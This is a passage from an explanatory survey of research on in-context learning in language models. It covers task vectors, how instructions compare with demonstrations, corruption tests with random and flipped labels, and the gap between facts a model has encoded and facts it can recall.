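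Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, looked for task learning in a setting where they knew every task a model had seen. Each task was a list of eight weights, w, and the output for an input x was w · x plus noise. They trained transformers on M such lists, then tested them on new ones with up to 16 examples. A Bayesian who believed that only the M training tasks existed would average their weights, with task i counting in proportion to

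exp(−(squared error of task i, summed over the examples) / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like this and did badly on new tasks. With more, they increasingly outperformed it. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, they crossed a threshold beyond which they closely matched ridge regression, the best method here when any list of weights is possible.

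Below the threshold, more training on the same tasks made the models rely more on those tasks. Above it, more training made them better at new tasks, even though relying only on the training tasks would have given a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the pretraining tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes both kinds of behaviour as Bayesian, but with different priors. One prior includes only the tasks seen in training, while the other covers the whole distribution those tasks came from. On this reading, the formula can still hold, but π(t) is a prior the model has generalised from its training data, so a task can have positive prior probability without appearing in that data.

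Researchers disagree about why diversity matters. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds two thresholds of task diversity. At the lower one, memorising the tasks becomes slower than learning a general solution. The higher one probably reflects the model's limited capacity to represent separate tasks. In the simplified model of *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), the general solution comes first and later gives way to one specialised for the training tasks. The general solution lasts longer when there are more training tasks. The threshold in the regression experiments may therefore have depended on when training stopped, although Raventós and colleagues found no change in it when they trained some smaller models for four times as long.

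The new tasks in these experiments were all of a familiar kind, because only the weights changed. A haulage firm's practice of adding 20% to every driving time might be new to a language model in the same limited sense. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as a separate task in ordinary text, let alone how many tasks a corpus contains.

A model may also be able to do an unfamiliar task by breaking it into familiar ones. Tong and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on six-digit addition and a few other operations, then had it add seven-digit numbers by following a fixed plan. A plan worked better when it used only operations the model had learned, and one that required seven-digit additions did worse than asking for the answer directly. The experiment involved finetuning, so it shows that familiar steps help but not what a prompt alone can achieve.

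### Looking for the task inside the model

If a model infers a task from its prompt, its internal activity should contain some trace of that task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a model often compresses the demonstrations into a single vector. The model can then do the task on a new input using this vector instead of the demonstrations.

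*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) traced a similar vector to a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Adding this function vector to the model's activity made the model carry out the task on prompts without demonstrations and on ordinary text. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that the two methods extract similar representations, which are active mainly at certain tokens, such as the colon before an answer.

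These vectors are good evidence that a demonstrated task has a compact representation that affects what the model does. They don't show that the model calculates probabilities over tasks. Because the experiments used demonstrations, they also don't show whether instructions produce the same representation.

### Comparing instructions with demonstrations

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the method to instructions, using 50 datasets of simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. For demonstrations, they followed Todd and colleagues' procedure:

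1. Record each attention head's average output on prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Shuffle the labels in the demonstrations so that they no longer convey the task.
3. Replace one head's output with its recorded average and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Select the 20 heads with the largest effect and add up their average outputs to get the function vector.

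To get vectors from instructions, the researchers replaced the shuffled demonstrations with three kinds of uninformative text: random tokens, passages from Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with no instruction or demonstrations.

Most of the heads selected for instructions differed from those selected for demonstrations. The two sets of top 20 heads shared 7 in both versions of Llama 3.2 3B and only 4 in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Even 4 is far more than chance, since Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads and two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 on average. Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and demonstrations use distinct but partly overlapping mechanisms.

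Adding both vectors generally worked better than adding either one alone, except in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The two vectors might therefore carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice did about as well as adding both, so part of the benefit came from a stronger signal.

Instruction vectors were much more effective in post-trained models than in base models. When Davidson and colleagues added vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models, three of the base models improved substantially. Those three could evidently do more of the tasks than their responses to the instructions had shown.

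Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more overlap by selecting heads differently. They translated each head's output into the words it made most likely and looked for words that describe the task. For example, prompts asking for antonyms activate heads whose outputs translate to "opposite" and "reverse". In the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and demonstrations. The heads' activity, whether it came from instructions or demonstrations, also had similar effects on a prompt that doesn't specify a task, such as "Japan:".

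The two results are compatible because they concern different heads. Instructions and demonstrations may affect the model by partly separate routes and then activate some of the same representations. The heads that Yang and colleagues identified accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so other mechanisms must matter too. Their criterion was also fairly loose, because a head counted if one of its ten most likely words described the task in at least 10% of the prompts.

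Yang and colleagues' results also fit the idea of accumulating evidence. In 14 of 17 tasks, the number of active task heads or the strength of their output rose with accuracy as the researchers added demonstrations. Ambiguous demonstrations activated competing tasks. In "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea", for example, North Korea could be either the missile's producer or its country. After these demonstrations, the model completed "Bluesmobile" with "America" instead of the manufacturer, Dodge.

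In the Bayesian formula, an instruction and a set of demonstrations are interchangeable if they favour the same tasks by the same amount. In an actual model, either can substitute for the other, but one may activate the right task strongly while the other barely does, even if a person would learn the same thing from both. Adding an instruction to demonstrations can therefore help even when it gives the model no new information. When Yang and colleagues artificially strengthened the task heads' output, some prompts that had failed began to produce the right answer without any change in wording.

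## What models do when instructions or examples are wrong

If a prompt only has to identify a task the model can already do, some mistakes in the prompt shouldn't matter. For example, a few film reviews with the wrong labels still make it fairly obvious that the task is to label film reviews. Researchers check this with corruption tests, in which they spoil one part of a prompt and measure how much the model's score falls.

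If the score stays the same, the model's answers didn't depend on the spoiled part of the prompt. As with a redundant instruction, the model may already know the information or be unable to use it. The information may also appear elsewhere in the prompt, or the questions may contain clues to their answers.

### What an unchanged score can mean

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from pairs of sentences and asked models whether the second sentence followed from the first. They measured the share of above-chance performance that survived:

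R = 100 × (s_spoiled − c) / (s_clean − c),

where s is accuracy and c is the accuracy of random guessing. Seven language models that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 70% on MNLI. They kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models.

Clues in MNLI's wording are a more likely explanation than memory of the dataset from pretraining, since performance held up no better on sentence pairs whose text appeared in a public pretraining corpus. The people who wrote MNLI's contradictions often used words such as "not" and "never", which remain when the nouns are removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this explanation on new sentence pairs that no model could have seen. Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on pairs in MNLI's style (50% to 75%) than on pairs without its clues (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, so that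 "not" and "never" disappeared, all seven models tested kept more of their performance on the pairs without the clues.

Prior knowledge can produce the same result. In BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, each question comes with passages of evidence. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the evidence, six models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. On the three most recent test sets, a simple classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the wording probably didn't give away the answers, and the models most likely already knew the biomedical facts.

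A drop in the score can also be misleading. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI questions. It kept only 22% of its performance by raw accuracy, but 49% after correcting for its preference for that answer.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known corruption test in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave six models 16 demonstrations and replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same set of options. Five of the models, including GPT-3, had only been pretrained. The sixth, MetaICL, was a version of GPT-2 trained further to use demonstrations. Min and colleagues scored each model in two ways, so they refer to 12 models.

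Across 26 datasets, using random labels in the examples usually lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. MetaICL's scores dropped by less than one point, so its extra training may have made it rely even less on which label went with which input.

Other changes to the demonstrations had larger effects. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. With the usual scoring method, replacing the label words with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. The models evidently used the demonstrations to identify the kind of text and the possible answers, then labeled the new input using what they had learned in pretraining.

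Some of these results are uninformative, however. With the usual scoring, three of the models were not significantly better than chance on many classification datasets even when every label was correct, so their accuracy had little room to fall when labels were wrong.

In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of wrong labels depends on whether the model recognises the task. To check for recognition, they looked, like Yang and colleagues, for words describing the task in the model's internal activity, such as "capital" after "France: Paris". When models recognised the task and no demonstration resembled the new input, random labels did little harm, and one demonstration helped almost as much as several. When models didn't recognise the task, they copied the label of a similar demonstration, right or wrong. Without a similar demonstration, they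 tended to repeat the first label in the prompt.

### Separating recognition from learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, designed a test to separate task recognition from task learning. If a model only recognises the task, it makes no difference which label appears beside which input:

p(y | x, the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ)) = p(y | x, the inputs xᵢ, the labels yᵢ).

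They compared three conditions:

- **GOLD.** The prompt has ordinary wording and correct labels, so the model can use both abilities.
- **RANDOM.** The wording is the same but the labels are random, so the pairs give no useful information about the task.
- **ABSTRACT.** The prompt doesn't describe the task, and numbers, letters or symbols replace the label words. The model has to work out from the pairs that, say, 0 means "positive" and 1 means "negative". The assignment changes at random from one prompt to the next, so pretraining can't supply it.

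The experiment covered 16 classification datasets and three families of models without instruction tuning: GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion).

Scores in the RANDOM condition stayed roughly flat as models grew and as Pan and colleagues added demonstrations. Even the smallest models beat chance with eight demonstrations, by about 10 points for GPT-3 and 5 for OPT. ABSTRACT scores started lower but rose steeply with size, and in the largest models with 32 demonstrations they were well above the RANDOM scores. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with the real ones, while LLaMA 65B did slightly worse. ABSTRACT scores improved less on tasks like MNLI than on sentiment.

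Recognition may still improve with size even though the RANDOM curve is flat. A large model that learns from pairs can also learn from wrong ones, which may cancel out any improvement in recognition. Pan and colleagues found that the gap between GOLD and RANDOM grew with size, as one would expect if larger models use the pairs more.

A high ABSTRACT score doesn't prove that a model has learned a whole task. The model may already tell good reviews from bad ones and only need to learn which is called 0. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could count as an advanced form of task recognition. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found some support for this in recent models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The models learned invented labels for familiar categories, such as animals and food. They failed with categories that their internal state didn't already separate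 clearly, such as those defined by the third letter of a word, and adding demonstrations didn't help. When Gao and Gao inserted the missing distinction by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%.

### Flipped labels

Flipped labels contain a rule that a model can learn, unlike random labels. If every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive", a model can follow either the demonstrations or the usual meaning of those labels.

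In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested flipped labels using 16 demonstrations per class. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the flipped ones would score below 50%. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for OpenAI's instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. GPT-3 base models fell no further than about chance, even at the largest size. Google's PaLM, also a base model, fell as low as 31%, but the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM never fell below chance.

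Instruction tuning also made Flan-PaLM better at learning "foo" and "bar" as labels. The 8-billion-parameter version beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points on that test. But the tuning apparently increased the model's reliance on the existing meanings of words such as "positive" more than it improved its ability to learn new labels.

The effect of model size can reverse when only one label is wrong. When Zhao and colleagues included the test input, incorrectly labeled, among six demonstrations, smaller models tended to copy the mistake, while larger ones relied more on prior knowledge. The two results are compatible because 32 consistently flipped labels are good evidence of a different rule, whereas a single wrong label looks like an error.

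### Competition during pretraining

In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked the two abilities through pretraining by running the RANDOM and ABSTRACT tests on successive saved versions of base models. They counted the abilities as competing if, from one version to the next, one score rose by more than a point while the other fell by more than a point. They measured the intensity of the competition as the size of the drop divided by the size of the rise.

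Every model examined for competition showed some, and a few showed it in more than half of the intervals. Models with less intense competition tended to have better in-context learning at the end (r = −0.59), and among models trained on the same data, larger ones generally had less.

This is weak evidence that the abilities interfere with each other, because two scores that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time. The correlation also comes from at most eleven models, which differed in size and training data. Wang and colleagues still made practical use of the pattern by combining the version best at recognition with the version best at learning. Together, two small models outperformed one with more than twice their combined parameters.

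### Misleading and shortened instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested wrong instructions in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* They wrote more than 30 templates for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some described the task properly, while others were irrelevant or described a different task. Models finetuned on a few examples often learned as fast with a bad template as with a good one. The choice of answer words mattered more than the meaning of the template.

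The models could learn the task from labelled examples, as in Hase and Bansal's experiments, so the result doesn't show that a frozen model would ignore a misleading instruction. Webson and Pavlick found mixed evidence on this for instruction-tuned models given no examples.

In *Did You Read the Instructions?* (2023), Yin and colleagues tested which parts of an instruction matter. They sorted the text of the task definitions in a large collection into eight types, covering the input, the action and the output, and then deleted one type at a time. Performance fell substantially only when they removed descriptions of the output, especially the list of possible labels. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) similarly reports that models finetuned with definitions containing only the possible labels did about as well as models finetuned with full definitions.

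These models were all finetuned on tasks written as instructions, so they had practice at guessing a task from its inputs and labels. The results also match Min and colleagues' finding that when base models are given demonstrations, the set of possible answers is one of the most useful parts of the prompt.

### Wrong labels in newer models

More recent experiments confirm that larger models follow flipped labels more, but their results for small models differ from earlier ones. Gao and Gao tested four Qwen3 base models on prompts with 12 demonstrations. They measured the margin, the log probability of the label that matches the demonstrations minus that of the other label. A negative margin means the model assigns a higher probability to the label that fits the usual meaning of the words.

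| Qwen3 base model | Margin with the usual labels | Margin with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 |
| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 |
| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 |

Half the sum of the two margins measures the effect of the demonstrations, and half the difference measures the effect of the words' meaning. For the 8B model, these are 3.90 and 2.85. For the smallest model, they are 1.07 and 1.10, so the flipped labels did affect its output, but the meaning of the words almost exactly cancelled their effect. Both effects were about 2.5 times as large in the post-trained 4B model as in the base version, so their ratio barely changed.

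In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. When given eight demonstrations whose labels were flipped, the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B gave the flipped label for 52.6% of short film reviews, compared with 7.5% wrong answers when the labels were correct. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot override the meaning of labels, because the "override rate" was exactly zero. But this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it is always zero. The accuracy figures suggest that the demonstrations moved the model about halfway toward the flipped labels. Each prompt also kept an instruction to classify the sentiment, which conflicted with the flipped examples.

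Newer work also found an exception to the claim that wrong labels do little harm. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), Qwen3-VL, which takes images as well as text, scored lower with shuffled labels than with no demonstrations, and the drop was greater for larger versions.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reproduced the finding that random labels have little effect, using simple tasks and base models of up to 8 billion parameters. But when all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", six models identified descriptions of dogs at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the prompt had both labels. In another test, where the labels were a mixture of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", four models gave those five words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%.

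The models used the labels to infer which answers were allowed, even when the labels contained no information about dogs or cats. Liu takes the nonsense labels as evidence against the Bayesian account of in-context learning, but a person who saw only those five answers might also conclude that the next one should be among them. A model can also answer wrongly after identifying the right answer. When all the labels were "cat", the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B still favoured the right answer almost every time, but later layers replaced it.

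### Instructions to give the wrong answer

A contrary instruction is a stricter test than an irrelevant one because a model has to change its answer to follow it. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) asked post-trained Qwen3.5 models to choose an incorrect option, report the opposite sentiment or double the answer to a sum. They counted how often each model repeated its correct answer under the contrary instruction, using only questions it had answered correctly under the normal one.

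| Multiple-choice dataset | Ignored the contrary instruction, 0.8B | Ignored the contrary instruction, 27B |
|---|---|---|
| RACE-M (reading comprehension) | 95.7% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 79.8% | 0.5% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 70.6% | 1.4% |

The smallest model usually chose the right option whether the prompt asked for a right or a wrong one, so it probably didn't need to be told to answer correctly. The request for a wrong answer gave it new information, which it failed to use. The 27B model clearly did use that request, but this doesn't show that it would need to be told to answer correctly.

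Larger models didn't always do better. On one set of arithmetic problems, the 27B model was more likely than the 9B model to give the ordinary answer instead of doubling it. The results for medium-sized models also varied with the exact wording.

### Adding more examples

If a model already knows a task, adding demonstrations should soon stop helping. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, July 2026) tested this with five small or older post-trained models. Each model had to sort 200 news articles into four categories listed in the instruction. Results are given as F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

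| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini are small enough to be chance. Llama 3.1 8B improved greatly after one example, which can't have taught it four categories of news. The example more likely showed the model how to answer. The two other Llama models did best with no examples.

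The falls are harder to interpret. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that a few examples interfere with what Llama 3.3 70B already does well, but they didn't test this. They used one fixed set of demonstrations, and two examples can show at most two of the four categories. Liu's experiments suggest that leaving categories out would pull answers toward the ones shown. Llama 3.1 8B's collapse with eight examples may also depend on the particular prompt, since Krishna Kumar measured 85.6% accuracy for the post-trained version on the same news dataset with eight examples. That figure excludes answers that matched no category.

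The program that extracts a model's answers can create an apparent effect. Dwivedi and Soni's first version missed many categories when Llama 3.3 70B wrote a full sentence, so the model scored 0.256 with five examples. With a corrected version, it scored 0.785.

Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis avoided this problem in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (November 2026) by comparing the probabilities of the possible labels directly. They tested five post-trained models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on natural language inference, with up to 15 examples and ten random selections of them. On MNLI, the scores of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B hardly changed with the number of examples. Phi-4-mini did badly with five or fewer examples, but with 15 it reached 80.7%, almost the same as Gemma's best of 80.9%.

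The label of a single example could matter more than the number of examples. After one example labeled "entailment", Llama 3.1 8B used the three MNLI labels in almost exactly the right proportions. When the example was labeled "neutral" instead, about 30% of the model's answers would have had to change to match those proportions. Mistral showed no significant effect of this kind.

*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) adds that examples can lower accuracy even when their labels are right. Rewording the inputs of correctly labeled examples reduced accuracy on film reviews, sometimes below the score with no examples. A drop in accuracy after adding examples therefore doesn't by itself show that the model learned a wrong rule from them.

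### Telling the explanations apart

No single corruption test separates prior knowledge from learning, but combinations of results can:

| Pattern of results | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The score is high without the instruction or examples, and the questions have no telltale wording. | The model already has the information and uses it. |
| Correct and random labels both help, but unrelated inputs or label words don't. | The model knows the task and uses the prompt to recognise it. |
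| The model does well with arbitrary labels, and its answers change when their assignment changes. | It learns the assignment from the prompt, though it may already know the categories. |
| The score is near chance with a correct prompt and stays there with a spoiled one. | Neither. The model may be unable to use the prompt or do the task. |
| The answers follow the most common or first label, whatever the input. | Neither. The model is copying labels. |

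The same model can show several of these patterns, and knowing a task doesn't stop it from being misled about how to answer. Llama 3.1 8B sorted news well after a single example, followed flipped sentiment labels about half the time, and changed how often it used each MNLI label after seeing just one example.

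## Task knowledge stored in the parameters but hard to reach

A model may have facts and methods of reasoning in its parameters and still fail to use them when it needs them to answer a question, as with Llama 3.1 8B and its news categories. In such cases, an explanation that repeats what the model has stored, or just mentions something related, might improve its answers.

### Answering questions without documents

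In 2020, Roberts and colleagues ran closed-book tests on several sizes of Google's T5, asking the models factual questions without giving them documents. On TriviaQA, the smallest model, with 220 million parameters, got 29.1% right, and the largest, with 11 billion, got 50.1%. A version of the largest model reached 60.5% after extra pretraining in which it filled in missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences.

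The models may have learned some of the facts from the finetuning before these tests. The finetuning can't explain the gain from the extra pretraining, because the finetuning questions stayed the same. But the extra pretraining may have added new facts or made facts the models already had easier to retrieve, and the scores don't show which.

Wrong answers are ambiguous in the same way, since the model may lack the fact or may have failed to retrieve it. Automatic scoring also rejects some answers that aren't mistakes. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 rejected answers on another dataset and found that only 62% were real mistakes. The rest were correct answers in different words, correct answers missing from the answer key, or responses to questions that nobody could answer without more context.

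### Ranking answers

A model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state may also give the right answer, Olympia, a high probability. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often the right answer was among a model's most probable next tokens. For Llama 3 8B, on questions drawn from the database DBpedia, the top token matched the answer 17.2% of the time, and at least one of the top five matched it 57.9% of the time. The second figure is probably much too high, because any token that shared three consecutive characters with the answer counted as a match, so "the" would match "Netherlands".

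Tao and colleagues' prompt also allowed the models to answer "unsure". With this response blocked, Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the most popular DBpedia topics rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. Allowing it had apparently kept the model from giving some correct answers, although blocking it presumably also led to more wrong guesses.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a stricter definition of knowledge. They collect many possible answers to a question and form every pair of a correct answer and an incorrect one. Given a method S that scores answers, the model's knowledge of the fact is

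K = (pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (all pairs).

The measured amount of a model's knowledge can therefore depend on the scoring method. External methods use only the probabilities of the model's output, while internal methods can use the numbers it computes along the way. If an internal method gives a higher K than every external one, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

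One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same number. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs. Three scoring methods gave these results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | How it scores an answer | Top answer | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | Probability that the model writes it | BMW | 3/8 |
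| External | Probability that the model calls it correct when asked | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) | 5/8 |
| Internal | A trained classifier's estimate from the model's internal state | Volvo Buses | 8/8 |

The study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and used another language model to grade them. If the sample lacked the dataset's correct answer, they added it.

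The internal method gave a higher average K for every model and every type of question. Its K was on average 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external method (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5), with a gap of 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Asking the model whether an answer was correct always worked better than measuring how likely the model was to write it, so the models could recognise some answers that they were unlikely to give.

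For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the internal method ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when counting only those questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

### What the classifier may have learned

The classifier, or probe, is a simple formula that gives each number in the model's internal state a weight. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, so its success might reflect what the probe learned from those questions rather than knowledge stored in the model.

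The probe probably didn't learn the facts themselves, because its training data excluded questions that overlapped with the test. Nothing in that data would have connected the B58 with Volvo Buses. The probe also has to rank answers to the same question, which it couldn't do reliably if it had only learned to detect whether the model found a question difficult.

The probe could still have learned to prefer answers that look like database entries, whether or not they are correct. The right answers in its training data all matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were random samples from the model. This could matter for the 9% of questions on which the model never produced the right answer, because for those the right answer came from the database and all the wrong ones came from the model.

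The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on 2,000 labelled pairs, while the external methods had no training. The definition requires an internal method to beat every external one, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three external methods, and a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

Even if the probe does detect knowledge, it detects a kind of recognition, because it uses the model's internal state after the model has processed both the question and a proposed answer. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked the answers perfectly but rated each as more likely wrong than right, giving the top answer a score of only 0.465 and the other correct answer 0.080. The study is good evidence that the parameters contain information that the models' answers don't express, but weaker evidence that a model could use this information unaided. Choosing the answer the probe scored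 highest from the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%.

### Encoding and recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used only prompts and answers to look for stored facts, so they could include models whose parameters are not public. They distinguish encoding a fact, which means having it in the parameters, from recalling it, which means being able to produce it when asked. Their benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, one of which is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

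In the test for encoding, the model receives the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears. In one version the model continues the passage, and in another it answers a question at the end. A fact counts as encoded if the model is right more than half the time in at least one version. The model isn't allowed to write any reasoning first, because it might then work out a fact it hadn't stored.

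To test recall, they ask four questions without the passage. Two go in the same direction as the text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two in reverse ("Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?"). A model knows the fact if it is right more than half the time on all four. Calderon and colleagues run this test with and without thinking, their term for reasoning that a model writes before its answer. This gives five profiles:

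| Profile | Encoded? | Known? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking |
| Encoding failure | No | No, even with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without thinking (26–34% according to the paper's results section). With thinking, they still failed on 11–12%. Larger models had encoded more facts but were not always better at recalling them. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while recall failures became more common.

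In models trained to reason before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. We would expect a smaller difference if thinking mainly helped the models work out new facts or gave them more chances to guess.

The gap between encoding and recall comes partly from the definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes at least one of two tests, but it must pass all four to count as knowing the fact. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of two 96% of the time and all four only 41% of the time, even though the tests are equally hard. Real results are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but it still makes the encoding and recall figures hard to compare directly.

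The same problem affects the comparison of rare and popular facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that rare facts are mostly hard to retrieve rather than missing, but the stricter test for recall would widen the gap in any case.

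Reverse questions are better evidence of a problem with recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, the tested models generally did no worse in reverse. They had evidently stored the connection in a form that let them recognise the answer in either direction, but producing it was harder in reverse.

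Two features of the benchmark probably raise the encoding figures. Its facts come from Wikipedia, which developers train on heavily, so models are likely to have encoded fewer facts from more obscure sources. The encoding test also supplies an average of 116 words of context, which can make the answer easier to guess. A passage about a Manchester band makes some venues more likely than others, even though Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess.

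A passage can help a model recall a fact even though it doesn't state the answer. Models often complete a passage correctly but then fail when asked about the same fact without it.

### Extra computation and related facts

Thinking can help a model remember where Oasis first played, even though there is nothing to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose reasoning a user can switch on or off. The first is that writing more tokens gives the model more computation before it answers. The second is that the reasoning brings up related facts, which help it recall the answer.

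To test the first explanation, they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This text contains no information about the question, but accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, rose from 0.206 to 0.262. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the improvement didn't come just from switching the model into its reasoning mode. More repetition helped only up to a point, and performance on SimpleQA-Verified declined when the text was longer than about 2,000 tokens.

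The table gives the percentage of correct answers on this dataset and on EntityQuestions, which has simpler wording:

| Reasoning before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think.", repeated | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Only reasoning that states facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Only reasoning whose stated facts are all correct | 31.3 | 59.8 |

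The first two rows come from a different analysis than the last three. If the two analyses are comparable, meaningless text accounted for most of the improvement when the model gave a single answer. Gekhman and colleagues still attribute most of the benefit to the content of the reasoning, because they focus on whether the model finds the right answer in up to 100 attempts. On a measure that gives more weight to larger numbers of attempts, no amount of meaningless text matched real reasoning.

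To test the second explanation, Gekhman and colleagues had a language model extract the facts stated in each piece of reasoning. They removed any that repeated the question or gave its answer. They then switched reasoning off and gave Gemini the remaining facts in the prompt. Gemini did considerably better than with meaningless text of similar length, and recovered most of the benefit of reasoning over many attempts. They call this effect factual priming.

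In one example, researchers asked Gemini to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. When the researchers turned reasoning off and gave it that list without the statement about the tenth king, it was still correct. When they replaced the list with meaningless text, it named the seventh king.

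Gemini had written all these facts itself, so everything in the list was already stored in its parameters. Writing the facts out still made the answer easier to produce. However, the filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the answer's name could still appear in another fact. The model may then only have had to pick it out of the list.

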